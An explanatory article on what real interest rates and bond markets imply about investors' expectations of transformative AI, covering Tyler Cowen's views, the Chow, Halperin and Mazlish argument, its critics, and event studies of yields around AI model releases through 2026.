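# Tyler Cowen on what interest rates and financial markets imply about transformative AI

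## How could interest rates show whether investors expect transformative AI?

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In January 2023 he pointed his readers to an argument that bond prices already reflect investors' expectations about artificial intelligence (AI). Cowen has also predicted that AI will raise inflation-adjusted interest rates. He presses people who fear an AI catastrophe to back that view with money.

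The argument Cowen linked to comes from *AGI and the EMH*, which Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish posted on January 10, 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about risks from AI. The post is about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% and expects prices to rise by 3% earns a real rate of about 2%. They define transformative AI as technology that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the paper that grew out of the post, divides this into "aligned" AI, which pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction.

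### Why abundance and extinction both raise rates

People generally prefer to spread their spending over time, which economists call consumption smoothing, because of falling marginal utility, meaning that an extra dollar adds less the more a person already spends. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years therefore gains little by saving today, and someone who expects everyone to be dead by then gains nothing, so both save less. When people expect either outcome, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

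The textbook rule for this is short:

real interest rate = time preference + extinction risk + (growth × how fast marginal utility falls)

Chow and colleagues write the rule as r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, g is growth, and ρ combines time preference, or impatience, with extinction risk. The factor σ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If utility is logarithmic, a common assumption, σ equals 1, and doubling someone's spending halves the value of their next dollar. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

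That version assumes everyone knows the future. In an invented one-year example, people know only the probabilities, with logarithmic utility and 1% time preference as before. Lending and borrowing balance when 1 plus the real rate equals 1.01 divided by the average value of a dollar next year, measured against a dollar now. If consumption is certain to grow by 2%, next year's dollar is worth 1/1.02, or 0.980, and the rate is about 3.0%. If there is a 10% chance that consumption doubles within the year and it otherwise grows by 2%, the average falls to 0.932, because a dollar is worth only 0.5 if consumption doubles, and the rate rises to about 8.3%. If the 10% chance is of extinction instead, in which case the dollar is worth nothing, the average falls to 0.882 and the rate rises to about 14.5%. Extinction raises the rate more than doubled consumption does because richer people still have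 some use for a dollar.

Another variation on the same invented numbers shows a weakness in this reasoning. If the economy has a 10% chance of doubling its consumption and a 10% chance of halving it, average growth is 6.6%, more than three times the ordinary figure, but the real rate falls to about −2.4%. A dollar is worth twice as much in the bad year, so people save more to prepare for it, which economists call precautionary saving. Chow and colleagues account for this by subtracting a term for the variance of growth in their formula under uncertainty.

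Transformative AI is closely linked to high interest rates if it makes nearly everybody richer or kills everybody, but much less closely if it makes some people rich and others poor. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a model with unequal households in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The 2023 post had considered inequality and played it down. It argued that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the winners' wish to spend early would dominate, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefits across the whole economy. The second point is reasonable for 30% growth but less reassuring for 11%.

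Long-term interest rates at the time were low, which doesn't fit with lenders expecting either to become extremely rich or to die. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, but it averaged 0.7% over that year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond, whose payments rise with prices, at a real rate of −2.4%. A buyer who holds that bond to the end gets back roughly 30 pence of purchasing power for each pound invested. Austria had a 100-year bond yielding under 3% before adjusting for inflation.

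Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors are right to judge transformative AI unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. The paper leans towards long AI timelines, meaning estimates that put transformative AI far off, because it starts from the efficient market hypothesis. This holds that prices already reflect the information available to investors, so nobody can reliably beat the market by using it. For example, after the Challenger space shuttle exploded, it was apparently possible to identify the responsible contractor from share prices before any official finding. The paper also cites the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 worked out from a 461% jump in lithium producers' share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium.

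They also acknowledge a problem that the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Nobody can test whether prices are right without a model of what the right price would be, so every test of market efficiency is also a test of the model. Low real rates are therefore compatible with long timelines, careless investors, or a mistaken rule connecting AI to rates. The post gave that third possibility too little space, and they have devoted much of their later work to ruling it out.

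### The evidence that rates follow expected growth

Cowen's "Third Law" is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. Chow and colleagues quote it as an objection to their own work, and reply that most researchers measure real rates badly. The usual method is to take the yield on an ordinary bond and subtract an estimate of expected inflation, which is often just an extrapolation of past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used the yields of inflation-linked bonds, which need no such estimate. This measure is cleaner, but its record is short, starting in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States.

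Higher real rates were associated with higher growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. The authors acknowledge that the periods overlap, the four economies move together, and many other things changed over those decades, including the ageing of populations. Taken literally, the fitted line predicted annual growth of 2.6% over the following decade from the American 10-year rate at the end of 2022, and 0.7% from the British rate.

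The November 2023 paper adds a stronger test. It uses about 30 years of surveys by the firm Consensus Economics, which asks professional forecasters to predict growth and inflation ten years ahead in 89 countries. The theory is about *expected* growth, so Chow and colleagues used these forecasts to test whether real rates rise when expected growth rises, and found that they do. Across the regressions that compare changes in one with changes in the other, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth goes with a rise of about half a point in the real rate, with individual estimates from roughly 0.2 to 1.

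In those results, expected growth explains at most a tenth of the variation in real rate changes, so other factors account for nearly all the movement in ordinary times. The authors reply that a growth explosion would outweigh those factors, which is plausible, though no country in the data has come near one. The estimated response of one half is also weaker than the one-for-one response they assume when they convert AI timelines into interest rates. Errors in measuring expectations would bias the estimate downwards, so the true response may well be higher. If it is not, a boom would raise real rates less than they predict.

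The evidence on extinction is much thinner. Chow and colleagues searched for studies of real rates under existential risk and found essentially none, so they rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they cannot show how a bond market responds when everyone faces the threat at once.

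### Turning AI timelines into interest rates

Chow and colleagues applied the rule to a well-known forecast to calculate how high interest rates should be. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, had estimated when computing power would suffice for transformative AI, and in 2022 she updated her median date to 2040. Chow and colleagues smoothed her estimates into a yearly chance of transformative AI arriving of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. Their model assumes that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% annual growth, and that the economy grows at 1.8% until then.

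The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's odds. The actual rate was 1.6%, so the model's estimate is too high even without AI, and the authors ask readers to look at the difference of about three percentage points rather than at the level. The timing of AI affects the rate far more than whether the AI turns out friendly. Moving the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

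| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The post's firmest claim rests on the bottom two rows. Real rates in the authors' data never exceeded 5%, so investors collectively were plainly not acting on even odds of transformative AI within ten years. The top rows are harder to test, because a rise of half a point could not be distinguished from other movements in rates. During 2022 alone, the American 30-year real rate rose by two points, which the authors attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Investors could have given transformative AI a one-in-ten chance by 2043, a belief with large consequences for policy, and nobody could have detected it from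 the yield.

The post also estimates how much money is at stake if investors are wrong. When rates rise by one percentage point, the percentage of its value that a bond loses is roughly equal to its "duration", a measure in years of how far off its payments are. Privately held US government debt came to about $17 trillion with an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise would wipe out 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for slightly more than half of that loss. The post counts only those bonds and rounds down to get "$1 trillion lying on the table". This is the total change in value if all investors changed their minds, and any one trader could collect only a small fraction of it.

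The paper has since gone through several versions. The authors marked the November 2023 version preliminary. They meant to prove causation by using announcements of new patents as shocks to expected growth, but that section contained only a sentence stating the result and the note "In progress", with no estimates. By December 2024 they had retitled the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* and stated in the abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Another version followed in June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi draw on the paper in the July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), and describe its cross-country finding more modestly, as a positive correlation of medium-term real rates with both expected and realised growth.

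The core claim and its exceptions remain. Growth would leave rates flat if people cared only about their standing relative to others, if nobody looked ahead, or if a stream of new goods kept extra spending valuable. The 2023 paper discusses these cases in its main text, and the 2026 version in an appendix. The headline verdict about the next 30 years has become less prominent, and the paper presents real rates as something to keep watching. Long-term real rates had risen by 2026, but in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why they did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

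### Why bonds rather than shares

Chow and colleagues give four reasons not to rely on share prices to measure investors' beliefs about AI. The most important is that hopes for AI raise the price of a share in Google's parent company, while fears that unaligned AI will kill everyone lower it, because the share would then be worthless. Both hopes and fears raise real interest rates. The firm that builds transformative AI also might not keep the profits, since a government might seize the technology, and OpenAI had at that time capped what its investors could earn. The firm might also not be publicly traded.

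The last reason is that a share is worth its future profits discounted at the interest rate, and transformative AI would raise both the profits and the rate. Which effect is larger depends on how willing people are to shift their spending between years, and economists have not agreed on a figure for this.

In replies to comments under *AGI and the EMH*, its authors noted that shares may be a poor guide to what investors expect and still be a good investment for someone who expects a boom.

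### Do bond prices contain a judgement about AI at all?

Most of the criticism concerned inferring investors' beliefs from prices. An early commenter on the post argued that prices aggregate traders' thinking, and that trading firms' internal messages would contain no probability of transformative AI to aggregate. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former professional trader, agreed with most of this and explained why prices still don't reflect the possibility. He argued that practically all the money in the world trades interest rates, and people with strong views on AI control almost none of it. Those people also have better uses for their capital, such as buying companies that would profit from AI. On his reading, low rates show that investors have not considered whether transformative AI is coming, rather than that they have considered it and decided it isn't.

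The authors replied that some very large investors had considered transformative AI. Cathie Wood, who runs an investment firm, expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years and growth of 30% to 50% a year. Masayoshi Son raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund because he expected superintelligence by 2047. But both bet on companies rather than on interest rates. And $100 billion is about 0.6% of the $17 trillion in privately held Treasury debt, which tends to support Mowshowitz's point about who sets the price.

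Another defender of the post argued that traders can't be excused for overlooking important probabilities, because they have every incentive to look for them. Both sides cited the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence. American shares began to crash only around February 20, 2020, weeks after members of the forum had started stocking up. One participant who later checked the case counts found that February 21 was the first day several countries outside China each reported ten or more new infections, so investors may have been waiting for proof of spread. Even if investors were slow to react, they were late by only weeks, whereas a failure to foresee AI would have to last for years.

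Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, argued that traders who foresee extinction have little incentive to bet on it. Far-sighted traders usually move a price early because they expect to profit once everyone else sees that they were right. If AI kills everybody quickly, traders who bet on extinction die before they can collect, and if they are wrong, they get fired. Even somebody who knew for certain that extinction would come in 2030 could profit beforehand only if many other people came to believe it several years early, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that.

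The authors replied that this family of objections proves too much. Every trader with an unusual insight depends on others coming to share it, so the same reasoning would rule out betting against any wrong price. They said critics needed to explain why AI is different. Yudkowsky's explanation is that observing a company's earnings or an asteroid forces traders to agree while the winners can still collect, whereas sudden extinction leaves no time for this. The original post had already conceded the point for an overnight catastrophe, but insisted that anyone who relies on it must also be very sceptical of markets.

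Jakob, another writer on the forum, argued that the same problem arises if transformative AI makes people rich instead of killing them. Suppose an asset pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. The money is worth nothing to whoever holds the asset then, because they will be dead or too rich to care. A buyer the day before knows this and will not pay for it, nor will a buyer the day before that, so the price falls to zero. Savvy investors who expect transformative AI soon will therefore spend a little more themselves, which leaves world interest rates unchanged. He thought something like tens of millions of ordinary savers would have to change their behaviour for rates to move. The real interest rate would then mostly reflect the expectations of the comfortable middle classes, and very little of what the best-informed traders expect.

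Borrowing is the obvious way round this, because the borrower gets the money first. In an example from Chow and colleagues, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year should be glad to borrow at any real rate below 100%, since there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay. The logic is sound, but the trade is mostly limited to the scale of a low-interest mortgage. Few lenders will give an individual a large unsecured loan for fifteen years or more, and a pension fund can hardly stop providing for pensions after 2045 because it expects its members to be dead.

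A better reply is that real rates can rise while money still buys things, if growth accelerates visibly over several years or AI first causes alarming but survivable damage. A trader who shorted bonds can then close the position and enjoy the gain. Jakob conceded that his premise, that money becomes worthless to everyone, came from the post and was unrealistic, and that many investors who expect transformative AI soon also expect their savings to matter afterwards. Those investors have a reason to bet on higher rates, but they also have a reason to keep saving, and a collapse in saving was supposed to push rates up.

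## What does Cowen think AI will do to interest rates?

Cowen took no side in that dispute when he shared the 2023 post, and he didn't say whether he believed its argument. His Marginal Revolution blog entry, *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), appeared on January 10 or 11 that year, and nearly all of it is the post's own summary. He called Chow, Halperin and Mazlish "all favorite thinkers of mine" and ended by saying he was pleased that they had written a companion piece on his Third Law. In November 2023, Chow and colleagues thanked him in their paper, among ten named people, for conversations and feedback.

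Cowen came closer to a verdict in February 2025, when he wrote in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that current prices "are not forecasting any kind of very rapid transformation" and that traders do know about AI. This is the efficient-market half of the 2023 argument, and it contradicts Mowshowitz's view that investors had never considered the question. But Cowen didn't specify which prices he meant, and for years he has argued that interest rates in particular are hard to read.

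### The Third Law

In *Tyler Cowen's three laws*, Cowen (2015) listed three laws he had coined while teaching macroeconomics. The first is that there is something wrong with everything, the second is that there is a literature on everything, and the third is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. He wrote that their common thread is not to have too much confidence in your own judgment. The Third Law is partly a joke, since it is itself a proposition about real interest rates.

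Cowen has listed several predictions about real interest rates that failed. In *No One Really Understands Real Interest Rates*, Cowen (2022) noted that the United States has run enormous deficits since Bill Clinton's presidency. Simple theory predicted that so much government borrowing would push real rates up, but they kept falling. Marginal Revolution's *A short disquisition on Cowen’s Third Law* (2022) gives more examples. When real rates rise, investment does not obviously fall, even though borrowing has become more expensive. Economists had concluded after long research that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has only a small effect on real rates. Then its monetary expansion helped push the real short-term rate below −4%, and Cowen had no good answer to why anyone would hold assets at that rate. He concluded that real rates on their own are not usually clear predictive signals.

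At least one of these puzzles has a fairly ordinary solution. Econlib (2015) answered a critic of the Third Law by advising people to reason from the cause of a price change, never from the change itself. Real rates often fall because the economy is weak, and businesses also invest less in a weak economy. But if rates fall because people are saving more, investment should rise. A plot of investment against interest rates that mixes these cases will show no clear pattern, even if both follow textbook theory.

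In their companion piece, Chow and colleagues agreed that economists understand real rates poorly and cited a list of seventy theories of what determines interest rates. They blamed the difficulty of estimating expected inflation, the risk of default on older bonds, and people's tendency to confuse real rates with nominal ones. The relationship between growth and rates also reverses with the time horizon. Over a year or two, a central bank that sets rates too high slows growth, while over decades, higher expected growth raises rates.

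Real and ordinary rates are easy to mix up, as one of Cowen's own questions shows. In a 2021 episode of his interview series, Conversations with Tyler, he asked the economist John Cochrane why forecasts of real rates had been wrong for decades. Cochrane replied that the failed forecasts he knew of were for ordinary rates.

The long-term, inflation-linked bonds that Chow and colleagues used avoid these difficulties, but not the problem raised on Econlib. Even a perfectly measured rise in the real rate can have several causes, including the one Cowen bases his own forecast on.

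### The forecast of March 2024

In a Bloomberg column on March 27, 2024, Cowen made the "bold prediction" that AI would reverse a decline of about four decades in real interest rates and push them up for a considerable period. He started from the conventional view that real rates fall as societies become richer and more productive, because there is more wealth to lend and lending becomes safer. The four-decade decline fits that view. The site Advisor Perspectives reprinted the column as *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates*.

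He gave two reasons. The practical one is that an AI boom would require enormous spending on equipment and buildings. The theoretical one is that the productivity of capital is a major influence on real rates. If AI makes a dollar of investment yield more, businesses will pay more to borrow it.

Most of the column is about where the spending would go, starting with chip factories and the power supply to run the chips. Northern Virginia, a data-centre hub, already needed the equivalent of several large nuclear plants to meet projected demand. Cowen also described less direct effects. If AI made desalination cheap, builders could develop more of California, Arizona and Nevada, and perhaps more of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He expected more spending on satellites, space travel and drone warfare as well. Saving would not keep pace, at least in the short run, because ageing societies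 are spending their accumulated wealth.

All of this could happen without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If AGI did arrive, Cowen wrote, it would resemble billions of potential workers joining the world economy at roughly the same time. He thought it plausible that this would raise investment by 5% or more of US GDP over a relatively short period. Helping human workers move and retrain would require further spending. Rates would stay high "at least for several decades", until AI had created enough new wealth to replenish savings and bring rates back down.

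Near the end of the column, Cowen called this "more a guess than a prediction", which is fair because he gave no figure for how far rates would rise and no date for when they would start rising. Almost any sustained increase would be consistent with what he wrote.

Real rates fell during the four decades when hundreds of millions of people in China, India and elsewhere joined the world economy, which also complicates Cowen's comparison of AI with billions of new workers. One possible answer is that those workers saved part of their wages, which added to the supply of loans, whereas AI systems need chips and electricity and earn no wages to save. Their owners would earn the profits instead. Cowen expected such wealth to lower rates eventually, so his forecast depends on the investment coming well before the profits.

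### Why high rates could mean less than low ones

Cowen argues that rates will rise because businesses will want to borrow more, whereas Chow and colleagues argue that they will rise because people save less when they expect AI to make them rich or kill them. An investor could accept Cowen's account while expecting growth of 3% a year and no catastrophe, so a rise in real rates would not by itself show that investors expect transformative AI.

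The amount of investment helps to tell these apart. If rates rise because people want to save less, there is less money to lend and investment falls, whereas if they rise because businesses are competing for funds to build data centres, investment rises too. The test is imperfect, since an expected growth explosion would probably make people want to save less and businesses want to invest more at the same time, but rising rates combined with weak investment would count against Cowen's explanation.

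Heavy investment and reduced saving both push interest rates up, so if Cowen is right about investment, an expected AI boom is even harder to reconcile with low rates than the 2023 post suggested. His mechanism therefore makes low rates stronger evidence against transformative AI, though it also makes high rates weaker evidence for it.

The two mechanisms differ less in standard theory than in ordinary language. The interest-rate rule describes the rate at which people are willing to lend. Suppose σ, the factor for how fast extra spending loses its value, is 1. If businesses bid the real rate up by one percentage point, households postpone spending until their consumption is growing one point faster. In a model with a single household that lives forever, a lasting rise in the rate therefore requires faster consumption growth, whatever caused the rise.

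In real economies, people save while they work and spend in retirement. Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule for a model that includes this pattern. It has an extra term that depends on population growth and on the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In a simple textbook case with generations 30 years apart, raising capital's share from a third to 40% adds about one percentage point to the annual real rate, even if output grows no faster. The rate rises because capital earns more while wages, which workers save from, shrink. This is close to the mechanism Cowen describes, and it shows that rates can rise in this way without a growth explosion.

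Four months later, Cowen posted evidence against part of his own forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Cowen’s Third Law, illustrated* (2024) quotes a study by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing, which found that productivity and demographics are not convincing drivers of real rates over long periods. Cowen's column relies on both, since he expected AI to raise the productivity of capital and ageing to hold back saving. He didn't comment on the conflict. Chow and colleagues distrust an earlier long-run series by Schmelzing because its supposedly risk-free rate jumps during the Napoleonic wars, which they think reflects lenders' fear of default. That is a good reason to be cautious about data from past centuries, though their own data cover a short period.

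### Half a percentage point of growth

Cowen expects AI to raise growth only modestly. In an August 2023 column, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), his best guess was that advanced AI would add one-quarter to one-half of a percentage point to annual US growth. His main reason was that US growth was higher on average in the 1960s than it has been more recently, even though the development of Korea, China and India has since brought a vast amount of human talent into the world economy. Talent helps, he wrote, but "getting stuff done is just very difficult".

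By February 2025 he had settled on half a point, still calling it "very much a guess", and he has kept to that figure. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 interview, reports that he considered a full point possible but not his central forecast. He argued that government, nonprofit organisations, higher education and much of health care make up about half the economy and change slowly.

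An extra half-point of annual growth raises incomes a lot over a lifetime but has little effect on interest rates. Cowen calculated that an income of $80,000 would become almost $215,000 in 50 years at 2% growth and almost $275,000 at 2.5%. With σ at 1, the extra half-point of growth adds half a point to the real interest rate, taking it from 3% to 3.5% in the simple example with 1% time preference. If rates respond only half as strongly, as the survey evidence suggested, they rise by a quarter of a point. The increase would be 2.5 points if σ were 5, the top of the range that Chow and colleagues consider usual, but most plausible values give much less.

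Their model also predicts a half-point rise for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043. An investor who is certain of the slow improvement Cowen expects and one who sees a 10% chance of transformative AI could therefore agree on the price of a 30-year bond. Halperin acknowledged in comments on the forum that the argument was meant for a roughly tenfold increase in growth, or death, and applies less forcefully to smaller changes.

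If Cowen is right about growth, most of any large rise in rates would have to come from investment. His forecasts for growth and interest rates can fit together. If a country invests an extra 5% of GDP each year and the new capital returns 10%, output grows by about half a percentage point more each year, before allowing for wear and obsolescence. But if slow-moving institutions prevent businesses from using AI well, returns will be disappointing and demand for loans will fall. If institutions are slow enough to limit the extra growth to half a point, it's hard to see how heavy borrowing could continue for several decades.

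Higher rates would also reduce the benefit Cowen hopes AI will bring to public finances. According to TBPN Digest, he thought that an extra percentage point of growth would cover the cost of US government debt without the inflation of around 7% that he otherwise expects for several years. If the real rate also rises by a point, as the rule predicts with σ at 1, the government gains much less from the faster growth because it pays more interest on each new bond.

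### Could better goods make rates fall?

In January 2025, the blog Marginal Revolution published *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which quotes a passage by the economics writer Nicholas Decker arguing that AI might lower rates. Neither Cowen nor his co-author, Alex Tabarrok, comments on the passage, so the post is not evidence of what Cowen thinks.

Decker objected that growth consists both of making more of what people already buy and of making things they could not buy before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mostly improves goods while their prices stay the same, he argued, a dollar will bring more benefit in the future than it does now. People would then save more to spend later, and falling interest rates could be the sign that AGI is coming.

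Better quality alone is not enough for this. Suppose that every product becomes twice as good at the same price. Each dollar then buys twice as much quality, but buyers already enjoy twice as much of it, so they value any addition less. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel and a dollar is worth the same as before. If σ is above 1, the dollar is worth less. Decker's conclusion follows if σ is below 1, or if the new goods satisfy wants that nothing could satisfy before, giving people who already have plenty new reasons to spend.

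The second possibility is more serious, and Chow and colleagues had already conceded it as an exception. They took it from the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that new goods can keep marginal utility high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. The prospect of extinction would still raise real rates, because people would not be alive to benefit from the new goods.

A reply to Decker on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it. If so, faster growth would probably still make an extra dollar worth less, and most investors who foresaw faster growth would expect that too. Because new goods are possible, nobody can infer investors' beliefs about AGI from interest rates alone, but low rates are still some evidence that most investors don't expect it soon. The reply's reading of the past seems the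 better one, because many new products also appeared in the decades when expected growth and real rates rose together.

The strongest candidate for an exception, raised in the same exchange, is that AI might lengthen human life and give people good reason to save for an extra century. How much they saved would depend on what the extra years cost and how much they valued years so far away. The evidence on saving and life expectancy in Malawi supports this argument, because if fear of an early death raises interest rates, the hope of a much longer life should lower them.

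## Have markets priced in transformative AI since 2023?

Long-term real interest rates have more than doubled since Chow and colleagues published their argument. The real yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds averaged 1.42% in January 2023 and was 3.28% on December 2, 2026. The 10-year real yield rose from 1.29% to 2.91%, higher than every monthly average from 2003 to 2024, including the peak during the 2008 financial crisis.

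| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 (average) | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| October 2023 (average) | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| September 2024 (average) | 1.62% | 1.93% |
| May 2026 (average) | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| December 2, 2026 | 2.91% | 3.28% |

The 30-year averages come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 10-year averages come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025) and, for 2026, ALFRED's series of the same name (2026). The December yields come from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

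Nominal yields, those on ordinary bonds, have also climbed, to 5.07% for ten years and 5.42% for thirty. Over the past year, the 10-year nominal yield rose 0.96 percentage points and the 10-year real yield rose 1.06, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The gap between them, which is roughly the inflation investors expect, narrowed slightly, so higher expected inflation doesn't explain the rise in nominal yields. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, had already found in September that most of the rise in 10-year yields since late February was in real yields.

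The same has happened in other countries. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reported for Reuters in August that real yields were at their highest in more than a decade across major economies, including Britain and Germany.

The American 30-year real yield has risen by about 1.9 percentage points since January 2023. Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would be too small to show that investors expect transformative AI soon. In Chow and colleagues' model, an increase of that size corresponds to a roughly 30% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2043, while a 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. However, the increase is several times what Cowen's forecast of modest extra growth would produce through the same mechanism.

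AI is also unlikely to have caused all of the rise in real yields. The 10-year real yield averaged −1.07% in August 2021 and 1.52% in November 2022, the month that ended with the launch of ChatGPT. It rose by 2.6 percentage points before most investors had any reason to think about AI, and has risen by 1.4 points since. The later increase could easily have the same causes as the earlier one.

### Yields fall when a new model comes out

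Economists have tried to isolate AI's effect with event studies, which measure how prices move in a short window around a piece of news. They hope that unrelated news averages out over many windows.

Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If these releases made investors expect a growth explosion or extinction, real yields should have risen. Instead, they found that yields fell on both nominal and inflation-linked bonds. Nominal yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later.

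To check whether this could be luck, they drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and repeated the measurement. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of different bonds they checked. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%. A second test, which keeps the release dates but shifts the yields in time, gives 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one. The evidence is moderate and depends considerably on the choice of window.

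The result is stronger when the releases are split into good and bad news about AI progress, based on whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. The forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The median moved earlier around 17 releases, and yields fell clearly around those. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13. In the shorter window, the chance of seeing such a fall around the 17 by luck is under 1%.

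An earlier draft already reported falling yields. The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*, and seven of the 30 release dates in the July 2026 version are later than that.

There are still reasons for caution. Yields usually start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders get early access to models, but a long window also lets in other news. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The falls around good news remain statistically significant when any single release is removed, but not when certain groups of two or three are. The same method also finds no systematic movement in American shares as a whole or in those of the chipmaker Nvidia, which is odd because AI could raise the value of Nvidia's shares much more than that of a government bond.

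### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Under the simple theory, falling yields mean that investors expect either slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that each release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases, which is most of the growth a rich country can normally expect. Alternatively, each release would have cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points in total. It is hard to believe that investors would draw either conclusion just after seeing a better model than they expected.

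Andrews and Farboodi could also test part of the second explanation. A nominal bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day are both worthless if everyone is dead or too rich for the payout to matter. A change in the chance of such an outcome should therefore move both prices by the same proportion. But nominal bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years or more, so something else must also have changed.

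They discuss three other possibilities. AI might enrich shareholders while people who hold safe bonds expect to become poorer, as in the model with unequal households whose abstract appeared on Cowen's blog. It might enrich people who save most of what they gain, which would increase demand for bonds. Or faster growth might make US government bonds safer by making the government's debts easier to pay. This last possibility has less support, because the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

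The paper concludes that investors take the possibility of broad economic effects from AI seriously. That is reasonable if the result holds, but the result also undermines the original use of interest rates to judge whether investors expect transformative AI soon. If good news about AI lowers yields, low yields no longer show that investors think transformative AI is far off, and the rise in yields since 2023 would have happened despite AI progress.

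### The rise in the neutral rate

The neutral rate, often written r\*, is the short-term real interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four estimates of it based on bond prices. These estimates remove the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, so they are closer than raw yields to the short-term rates investors expect five to ten years ahead.

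Christensen and Rudebusch listed 52 pieces of news about the US government's budget and 26 AI releases, most of them taken from Andrews and Farboodi. They added up the changes in the neutral rate over the three days around each event, and did the same for Federal Reserve meetings. The neutral rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points across the four estimates from its low in 2020 or 2021 to the end of September 2025.

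| Three-day windows around | Change in the neutral rate |
|---|---|
| Budget news | +0.23 points |
| AI releases | −0.28 points |
| Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 points |
| All days | +1.16 points |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, but the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The net movement in the days around AI releases was downward. Christensen and Rudebusch call the increase a puzzle and suggest looking at global causes, such as weakening trade and financial ties between countries.

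Their windows are much shorter than those of Andrews and Farboodi, so other news is less likely to distort the result. This makes it more credible that yields fall when a new model comes out. But the two studies share most of their release dates, so they are closer to a repeated check of the same finding than to independent evidence.

The study provides little evidence about whether AI in general has raised real rates. The neutral rate rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, and the first AI release on the study's list is ChatGPT, at the end of November 2022. The data also end before yields jumped in 2026.

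A deeper limitation, which Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge, is that investors may learn about AI gradually, from earnings calls, rumours and seeing people around them use it. If investors become slightly more optimistic about AI on most ordinary days, but releases often fall a little short of what they expected, AI would raise yields over the year even though yields fell around the releases. The Metaculus forecasts are evidence against this explanation, since yields fell most when a release was good news, but they don't rule out slow learning between releases.

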